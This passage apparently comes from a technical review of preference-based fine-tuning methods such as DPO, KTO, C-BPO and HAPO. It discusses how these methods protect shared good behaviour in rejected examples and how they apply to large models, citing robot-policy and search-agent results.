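A third term protects the individual tokens of the rejected answer, since a bad answer can still contain correct grammar and sound reasoning. This term grows quickly as a token becomes unlikely. Before weighting, it adds about 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 21 for one with probability 0.01. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, though they used a single random seed. Their tests with individual terms removed support both the cloning term and the token protection.

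Adding a cloning term does not guarantee a better model. SLiC, an older method, also adds one to a loss based on the gap, but it never outperformed DPO in the comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues.

FMR already includes the imitation loss at full weight, which should protect good actions in the recordings but not useful behaviour missing from them.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, found another way to protect what good and bad examples share. They adapt a model to one user by treating that user's writing as good and other people's as bad. Most of the other writing is perfectly competent, so penalising all of it would also suppress general skill at the task. Their method, C-BPO, replaces the loss on the bad examples with

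[loss on others' text − overlap × loss on the user's own text if labelled bad] / (1 − overlap).

The overlap is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much the two kinds of writing have in common. Subtracting the second loss removes an estimate of the penalty on shared features, and C-BPO sets the result to zero if it is negative. Ma and colleagues report that, across five writing tasks, this worked better than the other methods they tested. The correction would also suit failed robot runs, since many contain a long stretch of correct movement, but someone would have to estimate the overlap.

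### What changes with large models

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model can erase skills it already has, whereas a small network trained from scratch has only the demonstrations to learn from. Xia and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 20 supervised runs in altered scenes and 20 of the original demonstrations, then tested it on the original tasks. Plain cloning lowered average success from 39.3% to 30.7%, KTO left it unchanged, and HAPO raised it to 45.3%. A reference policy can therefore be more useful for a large model than for FMR's small ones, because it retains abilities that are missing from the new data.

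Pretraining can also reduce the need for demonstrations. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when the pretrained model was good enough, KTO worked just as well without the cloning stage, while DPO always needed that stage for its best results.

Labels on large models usually cover much longer stretches of behaviour. After cloning, the larger Bathys model's searches averaged 51 rounds. If an agent searches sensibly for 50 rounds and then draws an unsupported conclusion, a single "bad" label lowers the probability of the whole sequence. Good examples with similar rounds can offset this only if there are enough of them. A person who marked just the conclusion would give a more precise signal, as FMR's step-by-step labels do, but would have to read the whole search.

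Large models also often go through repeated rounds of training and feedback. Xia and colleagues updated their robot model after every 20 supervised runs. Its performance kept improving, and the share of steps that needed human help fell. Chen and colleagues trained Bathys with KTO and then with reinforcement learning on new searches. The reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy on the 200 questions from 66.5% to 75.5%, six times the gain from KTO, and cut timeouts to 4.5%.
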